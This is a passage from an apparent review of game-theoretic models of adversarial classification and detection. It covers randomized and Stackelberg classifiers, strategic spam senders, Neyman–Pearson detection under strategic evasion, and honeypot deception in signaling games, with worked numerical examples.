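They tested this on handwritten digits, spam and malware in PDF files. The attacker did not play the equilibrium, but knew the classifier exactly and made the most damaging change within a fixed limit. Before the attack, all the classifiers had similar detection rates at a false alarm rate of 1%. Under attack, the randomized version was much more robust on spam and malware than an ordinary support vector machine, another classifier based on weighted features. The equilibrium version from Brückner and colleagues was no more robust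 on these two tasks than the ordinary one.

It isn't clear that randomness made the difference. A minimax classifier with no randomness, trained against the worst possible removal of features, also did well on both tasks. Both robust classifiers spread weight more evenly across features, so the attacker had to change more words to evade them. Secrecy can't explain the result either, because the attacker knew the classifier exactly. Rota Bulò and colleagues leave open the role of randomization.

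### A gradient attack and randomized smoothing

In image classification, attackers usually make many tiny changes to an image instead of choosing from a list of inputs. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) studies a zero-sum game in which the attacker and the defender simultaneously add a change of size at most ε each to the input. The attacker wins if the classifier's answer changes. The defender doesn't know the original input, so it must draw its change from the same distribution for every input. The defender in this game tries to resist attacks rather than flag them.

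The attacker's equilibrium strategy is the fast gradient method, which moves the input by ε along the most direct path to the classifier's decision boundary. The defender's is a form of randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input. The defender draws this noise only from the changes that protect the largest share of inputs, whereas standard smoothing draws it evenly from all directions.

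For a one-dimensional example, suppose the boundary is at 0, each side can shift an input by up to 1, and there are inputs at 0.4, 0.6 and −1.8. Without a defense, the attacker can push the first two across the boundary. If the defender adds 0.7 to everything, the inputs move to 1.1, 1.3 and −1.1, and the attacker can no longer push any of them across. But the same defense would move an input at −0.5 across the boundary even without an attack, so the best shift depends on where most of the data lie.

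The proof assumes that the boundary is flat near every input, specifically that no input lies within 2ε of a place where the boundary bends. The shortest way across is then the same wherever the defender has moved the input, so the gradient attack is a best response to every defense. Pal and Vidal consider this assumption reasonable because, in a common type of neural network, the bends take up no volume. But the 2ε zones around the bends do take up volume, and if a network has many bends close together, there may be little room left for inputs that satisfy the assumption.

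They tested the strategies on pairs of handwritten digits, using an approximate measure of accuracy. The gradient attack reduced accuracy from 99.9% to 53.3%, and the defense raised it to 71.2%. Against projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps, the defense raised accuracy from 71.9% to 94.0%. These results fit the theory, in which the gradient attack should reduce accuracy the most.

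Although the defense is a form of randomized smoothing, it doesn't need to be random. Pal and Vidal note that always adding a single best change is also optimal, and they used one in their approximation. The benefit in their game therefore comes from choosing the change to suit the classifier and the data. The defender in the classification game, however, does need to be unpredictable.

### Whether attackers play the equilibrium

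Few attackers solve linear programs to choose their moves. Dritsoula and colleagues point to studies of athletes, who randomize in roughly the proportions game theory predicts, probably because they learn how often their opponents make each move. Attackers who keep probing the same detector might learn similarly, though they often get less feedback than athletes do.

The defender in the classification game has a better reason to play the equilibrium: its guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker being rational. In the two-input example, flagging the high-reward input half the time yields −2.2 whichever input the attacker sends. However, playing the equilibrium prevents the defender from exploiting an attacker's mistakes. Against an automated script that always sends the high-reward input, always flagging that input would yield −1.4. But if the script's author noticed and switched to the low-reward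 input, the defender's payoff would drop to −3.4.

*Defending via strategic ML selection* (Farchi, Shehory and Barash, 2019) considers the same choice in a game where an attacker corrupts some of the features a model could learn from. Suppose there are two pairs of interchangeable features, and the attacker corrupts one feature in each pair. A learner that picks one feature from each pair at random ends up with one corrupted feature on average, compared with two if its choice is fixed and the attacker knows it. Since attackers may not play the equilibrium, Farchi and colleagues suggest that the learner could instead study the attacker's habits and respond to those, which carries the same risk as always flagging the high-reward input.

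The guarantee also depends on the defender knowing the payoffs. If detection reduces the attackers' payoff by 2 instead of 4, and the defender flags the high-reward input half the time, attackers get an average of 2 from sending it and 1 from sending the other input, so they will always send the high-reward one. The guarantee comes from the game's equivalence to a zero-sum game. Static prediction games generally lack this equivalence, so a learner who plays the equilibrium in one may do badly if the sender doesn't.

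### Computing the equilibrium

The classification game is equivalent to a zero-sum game that a linear program can solve in polynomial time, so it avoids the difficulty that led Dalvi and colleagues to compute single replies. Dritsoula and colleagues give an algorithm that can be faster than the linear program.

They also reduce the attacker's options by grouping inputs with the same reward. Suppose an attacker has ten turns and on each turn can hit one of three targets or do nothing. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. If the reward depends only on the number of hits on each target, there are at most 286 different rewards. The defender then needs to know only how often honest users produce each reward, which is much easier to estimate than the frequency of every sequence.

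These savings depend on a reward function that the defender can write down. Counting accesses to a server is easy, but estimating what every possible image or paragraph would be worth to an attacker is much harder. The methods for prediction games instead scale to many features by restricting the classifier and requiring smooth, bowl-shaped costs. Rota Bulò and colleagues also had to approximate the average losses, because they knew of no exact formula.

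### Treating identical inputs differently

In the two-input example, the detector randomly flags 80 of the 160 honest users who send the high-reward input. If a flag means a closed account or a frozen payment, those users can reasonably ask why others who did the same thing were left alone. Telling them that the choice was random may not satisfy them or a court.

Whether that is acceptable probably depends on what happens after a flag. People are used to random checks in tax audits and on trains, where an honest person loses a little time. Everyone who sends the same input also faces the same risk, so the detector doesn't single anyone out in advance. A fixed rule that always flagged the high-reward input would be more consistent, but it would falsely flag all 160 honest users instead of 80.

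In some cases the defender could avoid randomizing. The players in this model care only about their average losses, so a milder measure applied to everyone who sends the high-reward input would have the same effect if attackers lost 2 and honest users lost 1.5. A delay or an extra identity check might come close to those values. The defender doesn't have this option when it can only block an input or let it through.

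## Moving first: detectors that commit before the attacker chooses

Attackers can usually learn something about a detector by sending it test inputs, so a game in which both sides choose blindly gives the defender more secrecy than many real systems have. In a Stackelberg game, the follower instead sees the leader's strategy before choosing its own. A defender who leads has to solve one optimization problem inside another:

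choose the detector D that maximizes the defender's payoff from D and A, where A is the attack that maximizes the attacker's payoff given D.

If several attacks are equally good for the attacker, a cautious defender assumes the most damaging one.

### Knowing the odds and knowing the draw

In the two-input example, where the inputs are worth 3 and 1 to an attacker, the defender can guarantee an expected loss of at most 2.2 per attack by flagging the high-reward input half the time. No other strategy guarantees a smaller loss. The guarantee holds even if the defender announces these odds in advance, so moving first yields the same payoff as the Nash equilibrium. Because only 20% of senders are attackers, the loss averages 0.44 per sender. A defender who must commit to a deterministic rule does best by flagging nothing, and loses 3 per attack, or 0.60 per sender.

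Randomizing helps here because attackers know the odds but not the result of each draw. If they could see the result before acting, they would send the low-reward input whenever the detector was about to flag the high-reward one, and the high-reward input otherwise. The defender's payoff would then be −3 − 0.4q, where q is the probability of flagging the high-reward input, so any randomizing would lower the payoff.

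If a defender picks a random threshold and keeps it all week, a few test inputs will reveal it to an attacker. Drawing a new threshold for each input keeps it hidden.

The attacker can also move first. An attacker who has to commit to one input picks the low-reward one, since the defender would flag the other. The defender then flags nothing and loses only 1. But if attackers as a group commit to sending the high-reward input slightly less than 60% of the time, flagging it isn't worth the false alarms, and they earn almost 2.2 per attack instead of 1. This takes discipline, because each attacker would earn more by always sending the high-reward input.

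| Who commits first | Commitment | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | Flag nothing | −3 | 3 |
| Defender | Flag the high-reward input half the time; attacker knows the odds | −2.2 | 1 |
| Defender | The same, but attacker sees each draw | −3.2 | 2 |
| Neither | – | −2.2 | 1 |
| Attacker | Always send the low-reward input | −1 | 1 |
| Attacker | Send the high-reward input just under 60% of the time | −2.2 | 2.2 |

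### Models in which the attacker leads

In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton let the attacker move first by choosing how to transform the bad inputs. The defender then sees the new distribution and trains the best classifier for it. This order suits a defender who retrains after every wave of attacks, and it makes the defender's problem an ordinary classification task. The attacker has the harder problem of predicting how the defender will retrain.

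In simulations by Kantarcioglu and colleagues, each bad input that got through earned the attacker 1, minus a penalty proportional to how much the attacker had changed it. With no penalty and both kinds of error weighted equally, the best transformation the search found raised the attacker's average profit from 0.19 to 0.50. With a penalty rate of 0.2, the profit reached only 0.20, so attackers had little reason to change anything. The researchers conclude that defenders should choose features by how well those features work at equilibrium. For example, a sender's network address is harder to change than the words in an email.

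Liu and Chawla also made the attacker the leader in a 2009 model they tested on spam. Brückner and Scheffer object in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011) that an attacker who leads has to reveal how future data will differ before the defender commits to a model, the opposite of what one would expect from an adversary.

### What commitment is worth

In the two-input example, the defender does no better by moving first than by moving at the same time as the attacker, because its losses, apart from false alarms, equal the attackers' gains. Committing first can help when those losses and gains differ. For example, the spammer earns 10 from a delivered message and pays 3 to reword it, and the defender has a slow check that catches reworded messages. Running the check costs the defender 1 per spam message, and each delivered spam message costs it 5.

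If both sides choose at the same time, the defender runs the check 70% of the time, spammers reword 20% of their messages, and the defender loses an average of 1 per message. If the defender instead commits first to running the check 71% of the time, spammers do better by not rewording, and the defender's average loss falls to 0.71 per message.

This commitment is hard to keep. Once spammers stop rewording, the check catches nothing, and a manager looking for savings will want to switch it off. In a simultaneous game the defender would switch it off, so the outcome where the check runs and spammers don't reword is not a Nash equilibrium.

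Checking too often is also safer than checking too rarely. At a checking rate of 75% the defender loses 0.75, but at 69% spammers reword every message and the loss jumps to 2.24. A defender who is unsure of the spammers' payoffs should therefore check somewhat more often than the calculated optimum. If the defender estimates those payoffs from past behavior, attackers may behave misleadingly while the defender is learning.

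### Training a spam filter as the leader

Brückner and Scheffer apply this order of moves to the same kinds of costs as in static prediction games, so the sender sees the filter's weights before altering the mail. The learner only needs the sender to minimize a known cost. It no longer needs the equilibrium to be unique or the sender to be ignorant of the filter.

Two-level problems of this kind are hard to solve. Even when every cost and constraint is linear, they are NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all of them quickly. Liu and Chawla raised the same difficulty. Brückner and Scheffer get around it by assuming that the sender can move a message anywhere in the space of features and that the sender's loss is smooth and convex. They prove that the sender's best response then shifts each message along the filter's own weights:

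new features = old features + τ × (weights),

where τ is a single number for each message. One equation per message therefore replaces the sender's entire optimization problem. The learner's remaining problem isn't convex, so a standard solver may stop at a solution that is only locally best.

The simplest case is a sender who wants the lowest possible spam score for every message. If all messages count equally, τ is −1/ρ_S, where ρ_S is the penalty for altering messages, and the score falls by the squared length of the weight vector divided by ρ_S. With a single feature of weight 2 and a ρ_S of 4, the score falls by 1, so a spam message that scored 0.8 drops to −0.2 and passes. Doubling the weight would raise the original score to 1.6, but the sender would lower it by 4. Relying more heavily on a feature gives the sender more reason to change it. The learner's best response in this case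 is to require a wider margin for spam than for honest mail.

Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on small samples of old email from four collections and tested them on later email. They split each collection's test mail into 20 periods, which gave 80 comparisons between any two methods. The table shows how often their Stackelberg filter with a logistic loss for the sender was significantly better or worse than the alternatives.

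| Compared with | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Stackelberg filter that assumes a worst-case sender | 48 | 9 |
| Filter trained for the Nash equilibrium | 16 | 14 |

Assuming that the sender can see the filter made little difference compared with the Nash version. Giving the sender aims of its own, instead of treating it as purely opposed to the filter, seems to have mattered more. The advantage over ordinary filters shrank as the training sample grew. Each email was represented only by which words it contained, so the sender couldn't move it to every point in the feature space, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to these tests.

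The simulated sender changed spam far more than honest mail, even though the model penalized changes to honest mail at least as heavily. At one setting of ρ_S, it added about 10 words to each spam message and deleted about 12, compared with 0.3 of each for honest messages. Honest senders have little reason to alter their mail because they already want the filter to classify it correctly.

### Choosing between two classifiers at random

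Attackers rarely get to read a detector's settings, but they can watch its decisions. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove that if a defender can efficiently learn a type of classifier from data, an attacker can efficiently learn a close copy from the classifier's decisions. Randomizing limits how good the copy can be. Suppose the defender has two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and uses the first with probability p. However much data the attacker collects, the best single copy still disagrees with the defender's decisions on a share

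Δ × min(p, 1 − p).

Whether this helps depends on the type of attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker finds an input that fools one of the classifiers. The attack always works if the defender uses that classifier, and works with probability 1 − Δ if the defender uses the other. The attacker targets whichever classifier the defender uses more often, so the defender should use each half the time, even if one is much more accurate. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

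This is a small improvement when both classifiers are accurate. With error rates of 2% and 3%, they can disagree on at most 5% of inputs, so the attack still succeeds at least 97.5% of the time. Two inaccurate classifiers could disagree more often and would withstand these attacks better, though Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend using them. If the attacker can find an input that fools both classifiers, randomizing doesn't help.

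Indiscriminate attacks affect a broad range of inputs without much regard for the classifier. In the simplest version, an attack spoils the same share of decisions whichever classifier the defender uses. Suppose that share is 30% and the defender has two classifiers, with error rates of 2% and 5% on the remaining decisions. Always using the better classifier gives an overall error rate of 31.4%, while choosing between them with equal probability raises it to about 32.5%. The defender should therefore always use the better classifier, and this remains true in most of the variants Vorobeychik and Li consider.

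They also trained pairs of spam filters on different sets of features and switched between them at random. This made the filters harder to copy, but the benefit faded with more training data because the two filters became more alike.

### People who change their features without malice

Students who grow up in homes with many books tend to do well at school. If a school used this fact in admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a Stackelberg game between a "Jury", which publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant", who can then change their features at a cost before being classified.

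The Jury's payoff is the probability that its decision is correct for the Contestant's original features. The Contestant receives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of any changes to its features, so it will make changes that cost less than 2 if they turn a rejection into an acceptance. The game isn't zero-sum, since both sides gain when a good student gets in.

Suppose the school wants to admit students from homes with at least 50 books, and each extra book costs 0.05. Parents will buy up to 39 books, because 40 would cost 2. If the school requires 89 books, every family that started with 50 or more can reach that number, and no other family will try. The school makes no errors, but families that started with 50 to 88 books have to buy more even though they already had the 50 the school wanted. The Jury's payoff doesn't include this expense.

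The cost in this example depends only on one value for the starting point and another for the end point. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable and give an efficient algorithm that gets as close as desired to the Jury's best possible payoff, provided the Jury knows the cost function. For general costs, closely approximating the best payoff is NP-hard. The squared distance that Brückner and Scheffer use is not separable, so the two sets of results cover different cases.

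Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador. It was more accurate than a standard classifier, even when reviewers gamed the system only a little and the method's assumptions about how hard that was for them were partly wrong.

### Order of moves for deep networks

Minimax training is a Stackelberg game in which the classifier moves first and the attacker's gain is the classifier's loss. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, prove that this game has an equilibrium for neural networks of a fixed size with bounded parameters, provided the loss is continuous and the attacker can change each input only within a fixed distance. Perfect minimax training would find the equilibrium network, but the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training methods will.

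They also compare three orders of play on a finite set of training examples. The classifier's loss is highest, or tied for highest, when it moves first. The loss is lower when both sides move simultaneously and may randomize, and lowest when the attacker has to choose all the altered inputs before training. In one version of their small worked example, these losses are 0, −1/3 and −1/2.

The three losses differ because each leader must commit to a single network or a single set of altered inputs. If leaders could randomize and followers saw only the probabilities, the three losses would be equal, as they are for the defender in the two-input example. For deep networks, randomizing would require training several models, and an attacker might still find inputs that fool all of them.

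Gao and colleagues also state that minimax training with a particular loss gives the highest possible accuracy under attack for a network of that size. This loss is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so a negative value means a correct answer. The proof appears to have a gap, because the network with the lowest average loss doesn't always make the fewest errors. For example, a network with worst-case losses of −10 and 1 on two inputs has a lower average loss (−4.5) than an error-free network with −0.1 on both, even though it gets the second input wrong.

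### Stackelberg models of AI security from 2026

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, consider a defender who commits to spending on security instead of to a particular detector. The defender chooses m, the rate at which its own tests find a weakness, and μ, the rate at which it repairs the system after a break-in. The attacker sees both rates and decides how much effort to put into finding the weakness first. Let v be the attacker's gain per unit of time inside the system, r the attacker's discovery rate per unit of effort and c the cost of that effort. The attacker's best choice is to make no effort at all when

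m × μ ≥ v × r / c.

With v = 4 and r = c = 1, the product mμ must reach 4 to deter the attacker. If m and μ are both 1, the attacker makes an effort and, half the time, breaks in. Doubling both rates deters the attack, as does quadrupling either one. But deterrence may cost more than it saves, in which case the best plan is to accept some break-ins. In the paper's numerical example, when attacks are very cheap, the defender spends only on faster repair, which shortens break-ins.

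The proof assumes that discovery and repair times follow exponential distributions, that the attacker pays for all its effort in advance, and that both sides know every rate and cost. Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration and did not fit them to real attacks.

They separately prove, with proofs checked in the software Lean, that repeated testing eventually protects a system against any finite list of attacks. The result holds if each unrepaired attack has at least some fixed chance of being found in every round, every repair works, and later updates never undo a repair. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, the defender can be 99% sure of having repaired them all after about 1,150 rounds. The last condition is hard to meet for language models, since further training can weaken earlier safeguards. If the list of attacks keeps growing,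 there may never be a time when the system is fully protected, even though the defender eventually repairs each weakness.

In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026), the defender places a limited number of sensors in a computer network that an intruder has already entered. The intruder has to reach a valuable machine before the defender's next intervention, and any sensor on the route is certain to catch them. Kouam and Rass compare an intruder who sees where the sensors are with one who has only beliefs about their positions and one who knows nothing. They allow only fixed placements, on the grounds that network administrators need clear decisions and find randomized ones hard to carry out.

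A small example shows how much this restriction can matter. Suppose an intruder can take either of two separate routes, one with three steps and one with four, and has an 80% chance of completing each step in time. The defender has one sensor. If the sensor is on the shorter route and the intruder can see it, the intruder takes the longer one and succeeds 41% of the time. If the defender places it on the shorter route with probability 5/9 and on the longer one otherwise, and the intruder knows only these odds, the success rate falls to 23% on either route. An intruder who knows nothing, in Kouam and Rass's sense, considers every position equally likely and takes the shorter route. The defender can predict this and put the sensor there, so the intruder never gets through.

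## Signaling games: a detector that infers whether its input was altered

A detector usually has much less information than the follower in a Stackelberg game, who sees the leader's whole strategy. The detector receives one message and has to infer who sent it, or whether someone altered it on the way. A signaling game models this situation. The sender has private information, called its type, and chooses a message. The receiver sees only the message, updates its belief about the sender's type, and then acts.

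The usual solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which the receiver must update its beliefs using the sender's actual strategy. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) calls this condition belief consistency.

### Separating, pooling and hybrid equilibria

Suppose an app store can't tell honest developers from malicious ones. Each developer can submit an app with or without proof of identity, and either kind gets a payoff of 10 if the app is accepted. Providing proof reduces an honest developer's payoff by 2, while a malicious developer has to forge it. The store rejects an app if it is more likely than not to be malicious. Three kinds of equilibrium are possible.

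- In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different message. If a forgery costs 12, only honest developers provide proof. The store accepts every app that comes with proof, rejects the rest and makes no mistakes.
- In a pooling equilibrium, both types send the same message. If a forgery costs 3 and 20% of developers are malicious, all of them provide proof. The store learns nothing from it, still puts the chance of malice at 20% and accepts everything.
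- In a hybrid equilibrium, also called partially separating, the message reveals something but not everything. Suppose a forgery costs 3 and 60% of developers are malicious. Out of 100 developers, all 40 honest ones provide proof and so do 40 of the 60 malicious ones. An app with proof is then equally likely to be honest or malicious, and the store accepts 30% of such apps. A forger earns 0.3 × 10 − 3 = 0, the same as a malicious developer who submits no proof and gets rejected.

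The pooling equilibrium depends on what the store would believe about an app submitted without proof. Nobody submits one in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine that belief, and the definition allows any. If the store would assume malice, developers keep paying for proof. If it would still put the chance of malice at 20%, they stop paying, which leads to another pooling equilibrium where nobody provides proof and the store again accepts every app.

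Real players may not find the right proportions for a hybrid equilibrium. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had language models play a bluffing game in which a challenger gained 4 for catching a bluff and lost 2 for a mistaken challenge. In the equilibrium computed for this game, a third of the claims open to challenge are bluffs, so the challenger does equally well on average by challenging or not. Actual play varied from model to model.

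### The Neyman–Pearson test

*Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) applies signaling games to the Neyman–Pearson test, a standard statistical test that catches as many attacks as possible while keeping the false alarm rate within a chosen limit. For each message, the test computes a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that an abnormal user would send the message divided by the probability that a normal user would. It flags messages from the highest ratio down until the false alarm rate reaches the limit.

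| Message | Normal users | Abnormal users | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many failed log-ins | 2% | 40% | 20 |
| A few failed log-ins | 8% | 40% | 5 |
| No failed log-ins | 90% | 20% | 0.2 |

With a false alarm limit of 10%, the test flags the first two messages and catches 80% of abnormal users. With a limit of 5%, it always flags the first message, flags the second three times in eight, and catches 55%. No other rule with the same false alarm rate catches more, if the probabilities in the table are correct.

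### A passive detector

An attacker can make those probabilities wrong. In the model of Hu and colleagues, the attacker sits between the user and the detector and can replace the user's message with another. The attacker knows whether the user is normal or abnormal and how the detector works. A passive detector treats every message as original and applies the Neyman–Pearson test to it.

For abnormal users, the attacker minimizes

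probability of detection + λ × D(altered messages, original messages).

D is the Kullback–Leibler distance, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If f(m) is the original probability of message m and σ(m) the altered one, D is the sum of σ(m) × ln(σ(m) / f(m)) over all messages. D is zero if the attacker changes nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty for distortion.

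Setting the derivative of this cost to zero shows that the attacker should multiply the probability of every flagged message by e^(−1/λ), then scale all the probabilities up so that they add to 1. If the test would catch a share P of abnormal users without an attacker, the new detection rate is

P × e^(−1/λ) / (P × e^(−1/λ) + 1 − P).

The table shows the result for the example above, where P is 80%.

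| λ | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 10% |

At λ = 0.5, the attacker's loss is 0.80 if it leaves the messages alone, and also 0.80 if it avoids detection completely, because that requires so much distortion. Reducing the detection rate to 35% lowers the loss to 0.59. The attacker has no reason to alter normal users' messages, so the false alarm rate stays the same. At λ = 0.2, the detector flags normal users more often than abnormal ones, so an alarm makes it more likely that a user is normal.

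### A proactive detector

A proactive detector allows for an attacker in between. The defender works out how the attacker would alter the messages and applies Bayes' rule to the altered probabilities. Write σ₁ for the altered probability of a message from abnormal users and σ₀ for the same from normal users. The detector flags a message if the chance that its sender is normal is below a limit α, which is equivalent to

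σ₁ / σ₀ > β, where β = (share of normal users / share of abnormal users) × (1/α − 1).

Hu and colleagues present this as a Neyman–Pearson detector, but their α limits the share of normal users among the senders of any flagged message, so the rule depends on how common abnormal users are. In the original test, α limits the share of all normal users whose messages the detector flags.

The original likelihood ratio of a message, f₁/f₀, determines what happens to it.

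| Original ratio f₁/f₀ | Attacker's changes | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/ζ | Only rescales the probabilities | Passes the message |
| From 1/ζ to e^(1/λ)/ζ | Brings the altered ratio to exactly β | Could do either |
| Above e^(1/λ)/ζ | Also multiplies the abnormal users' probability by e^(−1/λ) | Flags the message |

The requirement that the altered probabilities add up to 1 determines ζ. The middle region exists because neither always flagging a message nor always passing it is stable there. If the detector always flagged such a message, the attacker would make it so rare among abnormal users that flagging was no longer justified. If the detector always passed it, the attacker would leave its probability unchanged, and flagging would be justified again. Above the middle region, a message is so typical of abnormal users that the ratio stays over β even after the attacker has reduced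 it as far as is worthwhile.

For the same reason, the equilibrium is neither separating nor pooling when λ is positive and finite. Complete separation would require the attacker to stop sending some messages, which Hu and colleagues rule out by assuming that normal and abnormal users can send the same messages. If the attacker instead made all users look alike, the detector would treat every message the same way, and the attacker would incur the penalty for disguise without gaining anything.

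The top of the middle region is e^(1/λ) times the bottom. This factor is 2.7 at λ = 1, 7.4 at λ = 0.5 and 148 at λ = 0.2. As λ grows without limit, the factor approaches 1 and the middle region disappears. The attacker then leaves all messages unaltered, and the detector applies the classical likelihood ratio test with a threshold of β.

At the other extreme, λ = 0 and distortion carries no penalty. If β is at least 1, the attacker can keep the ratio at or below β for every message, for example by making both kinds of user look identical, which leaves no message for the detector to flag. The defender is sure of catching someone only if β is below 1, and then the share caught is at least 1 − β. But for β to be below 1, the share of normal users must be below α. With an α of 5%, more than 95% of users would have to be abnormal.

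### Equilibrium ROC curves and the intrusion test

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false alarm rate as the threshold changes. Hu and colleagues compute an equilibrium version, which plots both rates after the attacker has responded. In the example with three messages, the ordinary curve shows a detection rate of 40% at a false alarm rate of 2%, and 80% at 10%. On the equilibrium curve for a passive detector at λ = 0.5, those detection rates fall to 8% and 35%.

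They tested the idea on 25,193 connection records from the KDD Cup 1999 data, which came from a simulated US Air Force network. Of these, 11,743 were intrusions. The detectors used a single feature, whether a log-in succeeded. By the counts, 96.5% of log-ins failed on abnormal connections and 29.1% on normal ones. (The paper's text swaps the two rates at one point.)

The proactive detector's curve lay above the passive one's at λ = 0.2. Over most of the range, the proactive detector also did better than a robust detector, which prepares for the worst distortion within fixed bounds. As λ increased, the proactive detector's curve moved closer to the one for undistorted messages. Hu and colleagues generated the attacks from their own model, so the test compares the detectors only against that attacker, not real intruders.

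The threshold used to plot the attacker's strategies, β = 6.533, is too high for this feature. A failed log-in is only 3.3 times as common on abnormal connections as on normal ones, so the detector wouldn't flag a failed log-in even in unaltered input. A lower threshold gives a clearer comparison. Suppose the defender sets α at 30%, which makes β about 2.67, and λ is 0.2.

| Detector's rule | Attacker | Abnormal log-ins that fail | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
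|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every failed log-in | None | 97% | 97% | 29% |
| Flag every failed log-in | Responds to this rule | 16% | 16% | 29% |
| Flag 41% of failed log-ins | Responds to this rule | 78% | 32% | 12% |

The second row is the passive detector and the third is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. When the detector flags 41% of failed log-ins, the attacker's best response is to let 78% of abnormal log-ins fail. That failure rate is exactly 2.67 times the normal one, so the defender is willing to randomize. By flagging less often than the passive detector, the defender gives the attacker less reason to disguise abnormal log-ins, and catches twice as many of them with fewer than half the false alarms.

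This gain comes entirely from choosing how often to flag. A passive detector with a false alarm limit of 12% would also flag 41% of failed log-ins and do equally well.

Repeated observations helped every detector. With 15 messages from each user, and with failure rates of 70% and 30% instead of those in the data, passive and proactive detectors both moved toward perfect accuracy, though more slowly than a detector with no attacker to contend with. (A later section covers long-run error rates.)

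### Which premises matter most

The defender has to know the share of abnormal users, because β depends on it. In the intrusion data this share is 47%, far higher than on most real networks. If it were 1%, with α still at 30%, β would rise to 231. A single failed log-in would then be too weak as evidence, so the detector would flag nothing even without an attacker.

The two sides may also disagree about the prior. *Hypothesis Testing under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Signaling Game* (Sarıtas, Gezici and Yüksel, 2019) studies a sender who transmits one of two signals through a noisy channel to a receiver, who must decide which was sent. If both have the same priors and costs, an equilibrium is almost always informative. If their priors differ, it may not be, even when both want the receiver to decide correctly. For example, a sender who is nearly certain that nothing is wrong may prefer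 to tell a less certain receiver nothing, because the sender expects the receiver's false alarms to do more harm than missed problems. Near the point where the two sides agree, a slight difference in priors or costs can change the outcome abruptly if the sender commits first, but not if both move simultaneously.

The price of distortion is harder to estimate than the prior. In the log-in example, a defender who believes that λ is 0.2 flags 41% of failed log-ins. If λ is really 0.1, the attacker disguises far more of them, and the detection rate drops from 32% to 13%, barely above the false alarm rate of 12%. If λ is really 0.4, the detection rate rises to 38%. Underestimating the attacker's costs is therefore the safer mistake here. It isn't obvious how anyone would measure λ, since the Kullback–Leibler distance describes how much the frequencies of messages change, and an intruder's real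 costs are time, money and attacks that stop working. (Uncertainty about payoffs is the subject of a later section.)

In Hu and colleagues' solution, the attacker also distorts normal users' messages, a distortion the log-in table leaves out. Their derivation lets the set of flagged messages change with the attacker's choice, so in effect the attacker commits to a pattern of distortion for both kinds of user and the defender then responds. In a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the attacker takes the detector's rule as given, so altering normal messages would reduce the attacker's utility without preventing any detection.

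This difference has a large effect on the log-in example. Under the formulas of Hu and colleagues, the attacker makes 36% of normal log-ins fail instead of 29%, and hardly changes the abnormal ones, because making normal users look slightly suspicious is easier than making abnormal users look innocent. Failed log-ins then fall exactly at the threshold, and a detector that lets ties pass catches nobody, compared with 32% in the table.

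To do this, an attacker needs access to normal users' traffic and must sustain the distortion long enough for the defender to adjust to it. An attacker who controls a router might manage both, but one who controls only their own messages could not. In *Detection Games with a Fully Active Attacker*, Tondi, Barni and Merhav likewise analyze an attacker who distorts data whether or not it comes from the honest source.

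### Deception that leaks evidence

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) models lies that cost the sender nothing but can set off an alarm. The alarm goes off with probability d if the message is false and with a lower probability f if it is true. If d and f were equal, the alarm would carry no information and the game would be ordinary "cheap talk", an older model in which lying has no cost and nobody can detect it. With a perfect alarm, the receiver could verify every message. The paper also contrasts its model with one by the economist Navin Kartik, who added a cost of lying, as Hu and colleagues do, but gave the receiver no evidence apart from the message.

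The sender has one of two types and sends a message that claims one of them. The receiver sees the message and whether the alarm went off, then guesses the type. The receiver wants to be right and the sender wants the receiver to be wrong. No separating equilibrium exists, because a sender whose messages revealed its type would do better by swapping the messages.

The main example reverses the usual roles by making a network's defender the deceiver. The network contains production systems, which do real work, and honeypots, which are decoys for catching intruders. Production systems are normally busy and honeypots quiet, but the defender can run a program that makes either look like the other. An intruder notices the program 90% of the time when it is running, and wrongly suspects it 30% of the time when it isn't. The intruder's payoff is 15 higher for attacking a production system than for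 leaving it alone, and 22 higher for avoiding a honeypot than for attacking it.

The equilibrium depends on how common honeypots are. When fewer than 9% of systems are honeypots, the intruder attacks everything. Between 9% and 19%, the defender makes all systems look busy and the intruder still attacks everything, even after an alarm. If 15% of systems are honeypots, a busy-looking system that sets off the alarm is still a production system 65% of the time. This is the base-rate problem again, but here it affects the intruder. Above 67%, honeypots are so common that the intruder always withdraws.

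The equilibrium is hybrid when between 19% and 67% of systems are honeypots. At 28%, the defender makes 53% of the honeypots look busy and 9% of the production systems look quiet. The intruder trusts a system's appearance when there is no alarm and assumes the opposite 83% of the time when there is one. The intruder's guess is then right 75% of the time for either kind of system, disguised or not, so the intruder gets the same payoff even if the defender plays badly.

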